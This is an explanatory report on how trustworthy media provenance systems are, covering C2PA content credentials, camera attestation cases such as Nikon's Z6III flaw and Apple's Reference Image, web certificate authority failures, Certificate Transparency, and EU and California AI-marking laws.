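All the test images in that study were AI-generated, so it doesn't show how the audit would treat real photographs. This matters because attackers can make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real, which Young and colleagues call *reversal attacks*. In one version, someone who wants to discredit a real photograph uses AI to make a trivial change to it. A watermark reader then correctly reports that AI was involved, and people dismiss the whole picture as fake.

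A second signal doesn't automatically help. The manifest may also record the use of AI, in which case the two signals would agree and both be accurate, but people could still draw the wrong conclusion about whether the event happened. If the manifest left out the AI edit, the audit would report a contradiction and put the photograph in the same category as a complete fabrication.

Young and colleagues suggest showing viewers which part of the picture changed, with a small copy of the original if there is one. Viewers could then see, for example, that AI had altered a patch of sky and not the people in the foreground. This works only if the manifest contains those details and social media sites keep them.

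An attacker can also do the reverse and give a fake picture a signed record that credits a camera. An up-to-date trust list helps if someone has reported the stolen certificate. Otherwise, even a careful checking tool may display the false record. Someone can misuse an AI detector in a similar way by making a synthetic near-copy of a real photograph and using the detector's correct result on the copy to cast doubt on the original. Young and colleagues therefore consider a digital signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real picture is fake.

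### Measuring joint failures

Separate accuracy figures for two checks can't show whether they fail together. To find out, a tester would have to run both on the same fakes and count how many both caught, only one caught and neither caught, then do the same for false alarms on real photographs. The fakes should come from generators released after the developers finished training their detectors. Outsiders should choose the files so that no developer can prepare for them.

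Such a test needn't be large. If two detectors each miss 10% of fakes, they should both miss about 10 out of 1,000 fakes if their errors are independent, and about 55 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Chance would rarely hide a difference that big. Testers would have to repeat the test as new generators appeared, and should report separately how a company's detector performs on that company's newest model.

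Access is a bigger obstacle than cost. *Fusion Under Component Failure* left out commercial detectors such as Hive and Reality Defender partly because their makers don't disclose their models or training data, so nobody else can audit or reproduce a score. Google's ban on bulk checking would also make it hard for outsiders to measure how often SynthID and a detector fail together.

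## Whether secure hardware can be the starting point for trust

A camera can sign a picture inside its own chips before anyone can edit the file. Leica, Google and Apple all sell devices that do this. A relying party then only has to confirm that a genuine camera signed the picture, instead of guessing from the picture's appearance, as an AI detector does, or trusting the stranger who sent it. But some person or company still has to say which cameras are genuine, and it is disputed whether a chip can ever remove that need.

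### Remote attestation

*Remote attestation* is a method for checking a device's state from a distance, for instance whether it is running the software its maker approved. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a common vocabulary for it as RFC 9334. In that document, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define four main roles:

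| Role | Task | Example for a camera |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about its own state | The camera |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce sound evidence | The manufacturer |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and endorsement against a set of rules | An online checking service |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | A newspaper |

A camera might carry out its part in a *secure enclave*, a walled-off area of a chip with keys that the camera's ordinary software can't read. In simplified form, the process would run as follows:

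1. On the production line, the enclave generates a private key and a matching public key. The private key never leaves the enclave.
2. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the public key. This is the endorsement, which tells verifiers that the key belongs to a real camera that protects it properly.
3. Whenever the camera starts, permanent code in the chip computes a hash of the *firmware*, the camera's built-in software, before running it. Engineers call this hash a *measurement*.
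4. The photographer takes a picture, and the enclave signs the picture's hash together with the measurement.
5. A verifier tests the signature, follows the certificate back to the manufacturer and compares the measurement with the manufacturer's list of approved firmware.
6. The newspaper receives the result and decides whether to print the picture.

The newspaper could send the evidence to the verifier, an arrangement Birkholz and colleagues compare to an employer running a background check. Or the camera could get the result once and attach it to the picture, like a passport. The second arrangement suits photographs better because a picture may reach thousands of people who have no contact with the verifier.

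### Trust in the factory

The enclave can measure the firmware, but nothing in the camera measures the enclave, so a verifier accepts it because the manufacturer says it works. Birkholz and colleagues call this kind of component a "root of trust", but the key that the verifier stores as its trust anchor typically belongs to the endorser, here the manufacturer, so the chain of trust ends there rather than at the chip.

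Trust in secure hardware also depends on the manufacturer's factory and suppliers. If a manufacturer creates the keys elsewhere and copies them into its cameras, anyone who sees a key along the way can sign pictures as that camera. Encrypting the key in transit requires another key, which someone must also have installed safely, and so on. Birkholz and colleagues point out these "recursive problems".

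Generating the key inside the chip avoids that, but the manufacturer must still make sure that each public key it certifies came from a real camera. An insider who got their own key certified could use a laptop to sign any picture, and the picture would pass every later check. An outside issuer, such as the printing house that certifies Leica's cameras, makes certificates harder to forge, but it presumably still relies on the manufacturer's production line to submit only keys from real cameras.

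A camera's owner can also attack the chip directly. The best-protected hardware has defences against people who open the chip, disturb its power supply or deduce its secrets from its power use. In 2025, researchers demonstrated physical attacks on commercial enclaves in Intel and AMD server processors, and both companies replied that their products aren't designed to resist such attacks. These results don't show how well a camera's chip would resist them, but a forger with a camera at home has more time and privacy than an intruder in a data centre.

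### The Nikon Z6III

A forger may not need to attack the chip. In September 2025, a Nikon camera signed pictures it hadn't taken, although nobody had stolen a key or broken the cryptography.

Nikon had added Content Credentials to its Z6III on 27 August, in firmware version 2.00, mainly for media organisations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack discovered that one of the camera's shooting modes would accept image data from elsewhere and sign the result. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes his first demonstration, a picture of the words "Hacked by Horshack!" that came from a camera without credentials. The Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site accepted it as authentic. Some weeks later, he got the camera to sign an exact digital copy of the AI-generated picture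 of a pug flying a jet, not a photograph of it on a screen.

Checking the camera's firmware wouldn't have prevented this. Version 2.00 was genuine Nikon software, so its measurement would have matched the list of approved versions. Attestation can show that a camera is running what its manufacturer approved, but not that the manufacturer was right to approve it.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September, suspended the service and later revoked every certificate it had issued. It told customers that the credentials on their existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance", so even photographers who had used the feature honestly lost their proof.

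PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains why the revocation didn't fully work. A camera kept its certificate until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service, so an owner who stayed offline could keep signing pictures. Checking tools also kept accepting the pictures, because C2PA's software could look up whether a certificate had been revoked but the available tools didn't do so by default. When Horshack turned that check on, his pictures were correctly rejected. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn the check on by default.

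heise online's *Photo news* reports that Nikon also switched off its own checking service for pictures from all its cameras, while other sites continued to accept the forgeries. A newspaper could therefore have got no answer from the manufacturer and a pass from someone else. heise thought that few fake pictures had probably circulated, because hardly anyone was using the system yet. Horshack himself believed that Nikon had done everything it could.

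Nikon promised to announce when the service would resume. On 25 August 2026, almost a year after the suspension, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) described the service as still disabled.

### Microsoft's case for enclaves

In January 2026, Young and colleagues at Microsoft found that high-confidence provenance isn't feasible when a conventional offline device, such as an ordinary camera, adds it. Most platforms can stop a thief from copying a signing key off the device, but they do much less to stop an unauthorized program on the device from using the key.

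Young and colleagues therefore want devices to protect both the key and the software that assembles and signs the manifest. Manufacturers could build this with existing technology, but they would also have to protect whatever goes into the enclave. Nikon's camera failed in this way when it applied a valid signature to the wrong input.

Phones are the easiest devices to secure. Android and iOS can detect whether an owner has removed the system's built-in restrictions, isolate the signing software from other apps, and attest that nobody has modified the software. PCs are much harder to secure, because developers would have to rewrite most of the applications involved. Some high-end cameras for news photographers have secure chips that cheap cameras lack.

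Young and colleagues want to keep offline signing because people in dangerous places often have no internet connection or would be unwise to use one. They recommend that certificates reflect how secure the device is, as C2PA's assurance levels now do, and that checking tools discourage people from relying too heavily on certificates from less secure devices. Otherwise, misleading records from insecure devices could damage trust in all signed pictures.

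### Apple's signature at the sensor

Apple has tried to solve the input problem by signing pictures earlier. In September 2026, it introduced Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max in which the image sensor signs its own pixel data immediately after capture (Apple, 2026). Other systems sign a picture after software has processed it, so an attacker who controls the phone's operating system could replace the picture before it is signed. Apple's Secure Enclave separately signs details that don't come from the sensor, such as the focal length.

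Software has to turn raw sensor data into a viewable picture after the sensor has signed it. Apple calls the signed data a digital negative and develops it on its own Private Cloud Compute servers. Rechsteiner (2026) explains in *«Apple Reference Image»* that the servers check the signatures and use a link Apple recorded during manufacture to confirm that the sensor and Secure Enclave belong to the same phone. A neural network then scores the data on whether it has the physical properties of real sensor output. Finally, the servers produce the picture and Apple's signing service signs it.

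Sam Gregory of WITNESS, whom Apple briefed before the launch, considers Apple's Reference Image feature the most reliable method of capture so far. Gregory (2026) notes in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that Apple keeps the workings of the scoring model private, which he finds defensible because publishing them would help forgers. The hardware-based check therefore also includes an AI judgement that outsiders can't inspect.

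Apple lets experts inspect the software that develops the pictures, and it records every version in a tamper-evident public log. Apple (2026) also published a report in which an outside auditor, Ernst & Young, examined its controls over the system that provisions the servers that run this software. The report covers the year to 30 April 2026 and doesn't extend to the camera sensors.

Apple and Google each hold most of the roles in their own systems:

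| Role | Google's Pixel 10 | Apple's iPhone 18 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Google's phone and camera app | Apple's sensor and Secure Enclave |
| Endorser | Google | Apple |
| Verifier | Google's certificate authority | Apple's servers |
| Where people can view the result | Google Photos or any tool that reads Content Credentials | Apple's Photos app or other apps on Apple's systems |
| The company's own image generator | Gemini | Image Playground |

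This doesn't matter for most pictures, but the check becomes circular if someone suspects that a picture with a genuine camera signature came from the same company's image generator. Google or Apple would then have to investigate its own keys, phones and servers. People can at least read a Pixel's signature with non-Google software, whereas Reference Images currently require an Apple device.

Anyone relying on Apple's system must also trust the company not to misuse its power to revoke photographs. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's explanation that it can revoke a single photograph or every photograph from one sensor. This is much more precise than Nikon's response, which invalidated everyone's pictures. But Apple could also revoke a real picture, perhaps under pressure from a government, as when Planet Labs withheld its satellite images of Iran. Nothing suggests that Apple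 has done this. A public log giving the reason for each revocation would make such misuse easier to detect.

The photographer's anonymity also depends on Apple. Apple's service signs every Reference Image, so photographers don't need public credentials, and outsiders aren't supposed to be able to tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) objected that this anonymity relies on Apple's cloud. Revoking every picture from one sensor seems to require an internal link between them.

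### A genuine camera pointed at a screen

Even a perfectly secure sensor records only the light that reaches it. Someone can display an AI-generated picture on a good monitor and photograph it with a genuine camera. The signature is valid because the camera took the photo, but the event it shows never happened.

For some time, apps that human-rights investigators use to capture evidence have checked whether an image is a photograph of a screen. According to Gregory, Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether Apple's fraud analysis does the same.

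heise online argues that photographing a monitor isn't enough to defeat the system, because a signed record also shows who took the picture, where and when. An unknown person in a small town who publishes a picture of the US president won't be very convincing, whereas an agency photographer standing outside the White House will. This is a fair point about photographers who identify themselves. But Apple deliberately leaves out the photographer's identity and doesn't rely on location, to protect people in dangerous places. The same choice that protects an anonymous witness removes the context that could expose a forger.

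Depth data may help detect photographs of screens without identifying anyone. A screen is flat, while most real scenes contain objects at different distances, and cameras with Content Credentials often store autofocus data that reveals the difference. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* claims that the company's 3D technology can confirm that the camera captured "a real, three-dimensional subject" and not a flat image on a screen. The technology works only on still pictures. Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* reports that Sony opened its Camera Verify service to individual photographers in December 2026.

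Sony's description gives no error rates, so the method's reliability remains the manufacturer's claim. Some genuine pictures will also look flat, such as a reporter's photograph of a document or poster, or a view of a distant hillside with hardly any measurable difference in depth. The depth result therefore has to be interpreted alongside what the picture shows.

Forgers can also try more than once. Suppose that a depth check passes 98% of real scenes and only 5% of photographed screens. The table shows how much a pass is worth to someone who initially thinks a picture has a 50% chance of showing a real scene, if a forger can keep trying and the attempts are unrelated:

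| Attempts a forger makes | Chance that at least one passes | Belief in a real scene after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 23% | 81% |
| 10 | 40% | 71% |
| 20 | 64% | 60% |

The manufacturer could make this harder by limiting how often one camera can fail. Apple already keeps a running score for each sensor, but the score is meant to detect data that a real sensor wouldn't produce, and photographing a screen produces real sensor data.

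Apple's time stamps may offer more protection in breaking news. A connected phone collects a signed time stamp from Apple about every 15 minutes and requests another after taking a picture. Apple guarantees that the phone captured the picture between the two. If the second stamp came ten minutes after an unexpected explosion, a forger would have had only ten minutes to generate a convincing fake and photograph it.

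Time stamps are less useful where communications are down. If a phone has been offline for three weeks, the window in which a picture could have been taken may be at least that long, which gives a forger plenty of time. If the servers can't verify the earlier time stamp, they use 31 March 2026 instead, a date before the feature existed. A witness in a blackout could have a valid signature but almost no useful evidence of when they took the picture. Time stamps also can't rule out a fake that someone prepared before a planned event.

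### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Independent laboratories could test whether a manufacturer's endorsement deserves trust. They should buy cameras from ordinary shops, so that the manufacturer can't supply specially prepared ones, and try to make the cameras sign pictures they didn't take. They would also have to repeat the tests after firmware updates, since an update introduced Nikon's fault. heise online suggests that camera makers jointly check new firmware, even if this delays a launch. Competitors would have a motive to find each other's mistakes, but they might also want to keep the whole system's failures quiet, so an independent laboratory would be better.

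The same laboratories could measure how often photographed screens pass a depth check. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% pass, they would need about 300 trials with no passes. The trials should cover different monitors, projectors, prints and distances. Testers should also try to beat the check, because a forger will choose whichever setup works best.

Revocation would be easy to test. A laboratory could sign a harmless picture with a test certificate, ask the manufacturer to revoke the certificate, and record how long each public checking tool kept accepting the picture. This would also identify tools that never check for revocation. Websites have had similar trouble with revoked certificates, so it would be unwise to assume that camera software will do better without such tests.

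A second endorser would reduce dependence on the manufacturer. If the chip's supplier and the camera's assembler each had to certify the key, a false key would need an accomplice at both companies. If each company independently had a 1% chance of having an accomplice, the chance that both did would be 0.01%. But if the second company signed whatever list the first one sent, its endorsement would add almost nothing. The original RATS work left the details of endorsements open, and newer work in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* fills in some of them.

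A newspaper could also act as its own endorser. Birkholz and colleagues describe organisations that approve only devices they own, instead of accepting everything a manufacturer has certified. A picture editor could record the public key of each staff camera when it arrived and reject any picture submitted as staff work but signed with a different key. Someone with a false key from the factory then couldn't impersonate a staff photographer, though this wouldn't fix a fault like Nikon's in the newspaper's own cameras. For pictures from a stranger's phone, the newspaper would still have to rely on the manufacturer's endorsement.

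## Who can catch and remove a bad certifier

Any certifier, whether of cameras, publishers or people, can be careless, hacked or dishonest. Those who rely on it then need someone outside the certifier who can notice the fault and has the power to act on it.

The web has the best-documented record of catching and removing bad certifiers. Every browser has a list of root authorities it trusts. Each of them can certify any website (Kong, James and colleagues, *CTng*, 2026), so a single bad one endangers every site.

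### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, electronic signatures and government services. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) investigated its collapse for the security company Fox-IT and reconstructed the events in *Black Tulip*. An intruder entered the network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. On 19 July, staff repaired a routine test that had stopped working, and the test then found certificates that didn't match the company's records. DigiNotar revoked the ones it knew about and hired a security firm. By the end of July, it believed it had contained the problem.

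DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google's websites, which attackers used for weeks to impersonate Google to users at about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. On 28 August, a Gmail user with an Iranian internet provider posted on a Google support forum that Chrome had blocked the site. The break-in became public 49 days after the first false certificate was issued and 40 days after DigiNotar discovered the break-in.

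The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers that still trusted the company then removed it. The Dutch telecoms regulator ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September, and a court declared it bankrupt six days later.

None of those who punished DigiNotar depended on it for income, although the government was a major customer and had to replace its own certificates. Detection depended more on luck, because Chrome caught the false certificate through an extra check it ran on certificates for Google's own sites. Without that check, Chrome would have accepted the certificate, as it would have accepted a false one for a bank.

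The extent of the damage was also hard to establish. On 31 August, a director of DigiNotar's parent company spoke of "dozens" of false certificates, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that tracks security incidents. Fox-IT later identified 531 and warned that the list was incomplete. DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs, so anyone who used them to judge the damage was relying on the system that had failed.

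### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

Symantec was a much larger certifier, whose brands included VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. In 2015, Google discovered that Symantec had issued a certificate for Google.com that Google hadn't requested. On 19 January 2017, a public post on a Mozilla discussion group drew attention to other questionable certificates. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the investigation that followed found that Symantec had let several organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time that their security was deficient.

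HTML Goodies' *Google Chrome to Distrust Symantec-Issued Web Certificates* (2017) reports more than 30,000 improperly issued certificates. This figure is less certain than Fox-IT's count for DigiNotar because Google's announcement of the final plan gives no total.

Browser makers could drop DigiNotar within days because few websites outside the Netherlands used it. Dropping Symantec that fast would have broken a great many sites, so Google did it in stages:

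| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 January 2017 | Public post about the certificates |
| End of July 2017 | Agreement on a plan to remove Symantec |
| 1 December 2017 | Last day for new certificates from Symantec's old systems |
| 17 April 2018 | Chrome rejects certificates issued before June 2016 |
| 23 October 2018 | Chrome rejects all certificates from the old systems |

The last two dates are the ones Google scheduled. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* confirms that Chrome carried out the plan in phases and describes the decision as a consensus among browser makers. The process took 21 months from the first post, and most of Symantec's certificates still worked during that time. A certifier with enough customers can therefore expect a gentler removal than a small one, even if it has a longer history of faults.

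Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. Competitors gain customers when a certifier is removed, which gives them a reason to look for faults and publicise them. In January 2025, DigiCert wrote about the effects of another removal, Mozilla's decision to stop trusting Entrust's root certificates.

### How Certificate Transparency works

DigiNotar held the only record of what DigiNotar had issued. *Certificate Transparency* replaces such private records with public logs that anyone can search. Chrome, Safari and Brave now require it. In the version that Kong and colleagues describe, a website gets a certificate as follows:

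1. The website applies to a certificate authority, which confirms that the applicant controls the site.
2. The authority drafts the certificate, marks the draft so that no browser will accept it, and sends it to several logs.
3. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time.
4. The authority puts these promises into the final certificate. Browsers reject a certificate that doesn't have enough of them, typically two, from logs they trust.
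5. Organisations called *monitors* regularly download the new entries. They look for suspicious certificates and can warn the owners of the websites concerned.

The logs must be append-only, meaning operators can add entries but never change or delete them. To make this checkable, each log arranges its entries in a *Merkle tree*, which summarises any number of entries in a single hash. With eight entries, the log hashes each one, then combines the hashes in pairs to make four, then two, then one. The log signs and publishes this top hash.

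To show that entry 3 is in the log, the operator needs to supply only three other hashes: the one for entry 4, the combined hash for entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash for entries 5 to 8. Anyone can then compute

top = H(H(h₁₂, H(h₃, h₄)), h₅₆₇₈),

where H is the hash function and the subscripts show which entries each hash covers. If the result equals the published top hash, entry 3 is in the tree. Engineers call this an *inclusion proof*. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with a billion entries needs about 30, or less than a kilobyte of data.

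A *consistency proof* shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose a monitor saved the top hash h₁₂₃₄ when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies h₅₆₇₈, and the monitor checks that H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈) equals the new top hash. If the operator had altered any of the first four entries, the hashes wouldn't match.

These proofs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate. A logged false certificate works in browsers until someone notices it and has it revoked, and the logs play no part in revocation. Kong and colleagues add that Chrome's own revocation list typically covers only a small share of revoked certificates.

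Even so, logs would have made the DigiNotar attack much harder to hide. The 531 false certificates covered 53 names. If each name had a separate owner and one in 20 owners had been watching the logs, the chance that at least one would have noticed would have been about 93%. An attacker who needs a single certificate for a small website that nobody watches would still have a good chance of success.

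### A log with two histories

A dishonest log operator can keep two trees, showing Google one without the false certificate and the victim's browser one that includes it. Both trees pass every inclusion and consistency proof because each is internally consistent. People can expose the deception only by comparing the top hashes they have received.

Researchers have proposed ways for browsers and monitors to do this, but nobody has standardised or deployed them. Browsers instead require more than one log, so an attacker has to corrupt two. Kong and colleagues point out that the certificate authority chooses which approved logs to use, so a corrupt authority can pick corrupt logs. In their system, CTng, the monitors compare what they receive and jointly sign the result. In tests, it supported 32 monitors and could tolerate eight corrupt ones.

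Only six organisations, including Google, Cloudflare and Let's Encrypt, run Certificate Transparency logs, and 13 run monitors. Browser makers decide which logs to accept. In *Where Trust Bottoms Out*, Hardman (2026) rightly argues that the system therefore redistributes trust in administrators without eliminating it. The redistribution still makes a false certificate harder to hide, because hiding one now usually takes at least three corrupt or careless companies instead of one.

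### Who could punish a content signer

C2PA's certificates use the same technical format as the web's, but the people who could remove a bad certifier have closer ties to the certifiers than their counterparts on the web do. C2PA's Conformance Task Force vets applicants, and its co-chairs include employees of Google and the chip designer Arm, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative. C2PA's steering committee governs the conformance program. The slides by Perry and Scouten show that C2PA can revoke a certificate authority's or a product's listing, but give no example of it doing so.

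Several companies on the committee have products on both sides of the check:

| Steering committee member | What it signs | Where it checks signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Pictures edited in Photoshop | Its Inspect site |
| Google | Photographs from Pixel phones | Google Photos |
| OpenAI | AI-generated images | Its verification page |
| Sony | Photographs from its cameras | Its Camera Verify service |

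Google also runs the authority that certifies its phones.

If C2PA's committee can't agree, a decision needs the votes of three-quarters of the members who have been attending meetings, according to the charter published by the Joint Development Foundation, the non-profit that hosts C2PA. C2PA (2024) named nine companies on the committee in May 2024, and C2PA announced in September that Meta and Amazon had joined. If all eleven voted, removing an authority from the trust list would take nine votes. The charter bars a company from voting on its own expulsion from C2PA, but not from voting on its own products or certificates. A company could therefore block the removal of its own authority with two allies, unless the program's separate agreements prevent this.

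Appeals go to the committee's chairperson, who considers them with the same committee. The program's agreements also provide for mediation, according to ToIP, but they are contracts between C2PA and the companies it certifies, so an outsider who has found a fault isn't a party to them.

C2PA members also can't publish what they learn in its meetings without approval. On the web, by contrast, certificate authorities must disclose their audits and incidents under the policy of the CCADB, a database that browser makers use to oversee them. For example, an incident report on Bugzilla, the public bug tracker of Firefox's maker, Mozilla, lists 286 valid website certificates affected by a labelling error at the authority Certigna. After Ayer (2025) raised authorities' logging errors in the public thread *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs*, one authority replied there that it had reissued some customers'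 certificates.

C2PA launched its program without independent audits. In April 2026, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* still described certification as largely self-reported, with no examination of a product's functions or source code. Some certificate authorities also adopt outside standards. One is Proof, which aims to comply with C2PA's specification. Under its policy, an internal body both writes the rules and supervises compliance, but the company also commits to WebTrust, an audit scheme used for website certificates.

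### A list that every checking tool must accept

The browser makers had power because each could remove a certifier from its own software. C2PA's checking tools have less freedom. Under the security guidance for version 2.0, a tool can add authorities to the trust list, but the list contains authorities "that all C2PA validators must recognize". If Google's authority failed and the committee did nothing, a newsroom could stop trusting that authority's certificates but might then have to give up using a conforming tool.

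Removal also works only if verification tools check for revoked certificates, and C2PA makes that check optional for privacy reasons. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* reports that, months after Nikon revoked the certificate for one of the forged Nikon pictures, Adobe's Inspect site reported the signature as valid and another conforming tool reported it as invalid. Neither tool mentioned the revocation.

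Removing a camera certifier, even if done well, would do more damage than removing a web certifier, because a website can buy a new certificate but a photographer can't have the camera sign last year's picture again. C2PA may therefore be as reluctant to remove a large camera maker's certificates as browser makers were to cut off Symantec's customers. Trusted time stamps could help separate pictures signed before a break-in from later ones, but only if attackers can't alter the stamps.

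Public logging could help C2PA detect false certificates. Its public lists show which authorities and products it has approved, but not every certificate issued. If authorities logged each certificate, Leica could look for any in its name that didn't match a camera it had built. Logging would help less with Google's Pixel phones, which use a new certificate for every photograph. Nobody could recognise a false entry among billions of anonymous ones, although an auditor could still compare the total with the number of phones in use.

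A scheme for news publishers separates some of these powers. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, confirms that a publisher is who it claims to be, and one of several outside authorities issues the certificate, so a forger would have to fool both. IPTC can take a certificate off its list if it has withdrawn its approval of the publisher and the authority refuses to revoke it. Otherwise, IPTC removes certificates only in exceptional circumstances and leaves revoked ones on the list, so anyone who relies on the list again depends on software that checks for revocation.

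### Finding people who don't exist

A website's owner can use public logs to spot false certificates issued for their site. When a certifier invents a person, nobody is in a position to recognise the credential as false. Even if a personhood issuer published every credential it had issued in a Merkle tree, outsiders would see only a long list of random-looking keys and couldn't tell which belonged to invented people.

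Privacy makes faults even harder to trace. Paquin notes that the authority that issued a C2PA certificate can always recognise it, which is bad for a whistleblower but useful to an investigator. A good personhood credential is designed so that even its issuer cannot recognise it. If a website discovers that an account belongs to a fake person, nobody can work out which enrolment produced the credential, which device was involved or who was on duty.

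Outsiders could still detect some fraud from totals. An iris scanner that needs at least two minutes per person and operates for ten hours a day can enrol at most 300 people a day, so a log showing 500 new credentials from it in one day would prove fraud or a fault. Inspectors could also arrive unannounced, count the people who enrol and compare the number with the log. Neither test requires anyone's name. But an issuer that adds a few false people each day would stay within the limits, and publishing totals for a very small site might help someone identify the people who enrolled there.

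An independent auditor could also run a sampling audit, picking credentials at random and asking their holders to prove that they exist. If a share f of the credentials is false, the auditor needs a sample of about 3/f for a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is about 300 people if 1% are false, or 54,000 if 1,000 of World's 18 million credentials are false. Many real people would ignore the request, and the auditor couldn't tell them from fakes. An issuer could also pay someone to claim a false credential. The auditor could collect biometrics to catch the same person appearing twice, but that would create a new privacy problem.

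Competition between issuers would give websites a simpler test, because a website can see which issuer each credential came from and compare how each issuer's users behave. If it bans 100 of 10,000 accounts from one issuer and 300 of 10,000 from another, the difference is far too large to be chance. It might reflect the countries where the two issuers operate rather than their honesty, but it would justify a closer look. Issuers could also send testers to try to enrol twice with a rival. That would expose careless checks, but not an issuer that secretly creates credentials for people who don't exist.

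Having several issuers also makes it more realistic to punish a bad one. A website can drop an issuer that serves a tenth of its users, but it probably can't drop the only issuer its users have.

### Browser makers had interests too

Browser makers have their own interests in deciding which certifiers to trust. Google makes Chrome, was a victim in both the DigiNotar and Symantec cases, and runs some of the logs. A company in that position could remove a certifier to help itself or to please a government. The European Union now requires browsers to trust certificate authorities that governments have approved, and limits browser makers' ability to remove them. Kong and colleagues see this as a threat to security, because browsers may have to keep a certifier they consider unsafe. But people who worry about the power of a few American companies could see it as a reasonable limit.

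DigiNotar's history doesn't fully support either side. The company was registered with a Dutch regulator and trusted by the Dutch government, and neither caught the break-in. But according to Hoogstraaten and colleagues' timeline, most browser makers acted only after the government withdrew its trust, though some had acted earlier.

Browser makers had good reason to remove bad certifiers. Users blame the browser if a false certificate lets someone steal their email, so the browser maker suffers from a bad certifier and gains little by protecting one. Browser makers also shared the power to remove certifiers. If Google had removed Symantec for a bad reason, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft could have kept it, and they could have used the public discussion to judge whether the evidence was sound. Mozilla still invites others into these discussions. *Results of 2025 Roundtable Discussion* (Wilson,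 2025) includes the full transcript of a meeting of 43 people about certifiers' compliance.

The objection is stronger against C2PA than against browser makers. Power is less concentrated in a steering committee of eleven companies than in a single browser maker, but a company that signs pictures has reason to be lenient with other signers because it may later need leniency itself.

### What a convincing record would contain

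Outsiders can examine the record of the web's certifiers. People who didn't depend on DigiNotar or Symantec exposed their failures, and similarly independent companies removed both certifiers. The record is imperfect. Hundreds of thousands of people may have had their email exposed before DigiNotar's break-in became public, and Symantec kept most of its privileges for months.

In the Nikon case, an unpaid outsider found the fault, but Nikon itself chose and carried out the punishment. The case therefore shows that an outsider can catch a bad content signer, but not that such a signer can be removed against its will. A better test would be for C2PA to remove a product or certificate authority belonging to a steering committee member, over that member's objections and on evidence from outside. C2PA could make such cases easy to judge by publishing who reported each fault, when, and how long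 the checking tools took to respond.

Detection can be tested without waiting for a scandal. With C2PA's agreement, an independent laboratory could obtain a certificate for a product that breaks the rules and record whether anyone noticed before the laboratory disclosed the test. A trusted auditor could test personhood issuers in a similar way by secretly adding 1,000 false people to an issuer's list and challenging outsiders to find them.

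## What the law requires of those who verify

Laws in the European Union and California now require AI companies to mark what their products generate and to let people check for the marks. Neither law requires an independent body to test whether the marks and checking tools work. By contrast, the EU's eIDAS regulation requires independent audits of companies that certify legally recognised electronic signatures.

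| Question | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's AI Transparency Act | eIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark? | Providers of generative AI | Large providers, and makers of recording devices from 2028 | Nobody, though approved companies certify signatures |
| Who must offer a checking tool? | The provider | The provider, while large platforms must show signed records from 2027 | Each government publishes a list of approved companies |
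| Who tests it? | The provider | The law doesn't appoint anyone | An accredited auditor, at least every two years |
| Who hears a dispute? | The EU's AI Office or a national authority | State courts, if a government lawyer sues | A national supervisor and the courts |

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but the deadline for systems already on the market is 2 December, according to a European Commission press release (2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

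The Act leaves the technical details to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July and 266 by 18 November. Of those 266, 103 had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list doesn't include xAI or ElevenLabs, but the Act applies to providers whether or not they sign.

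Signatories to the Code must generally put two marks on each file, a signed record and a watermark. Plain text can't carry a signed record, so it needs only the watermark. The Code requires a watermark on any text longer than 200 tokens, although it states that watermarks may be less reliable in shorter texts than in very long ones. In tests on open models, Nemecek and colleagues failed to detect the watermark in 61% of marked 200-token passages. A company could therefore mark its text as the Code requires and still have a detector that misses the watermark in most short passages.

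### What the checking tool must do

Each signatory to the Code must offer a free tool that detects the marks it puts on its content. If the content is available to the public, the tool must be too, but for now companies may limit text watermark detectors to verified experts, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. Under the Code, this restriction should end once more reliable detectors become standard.

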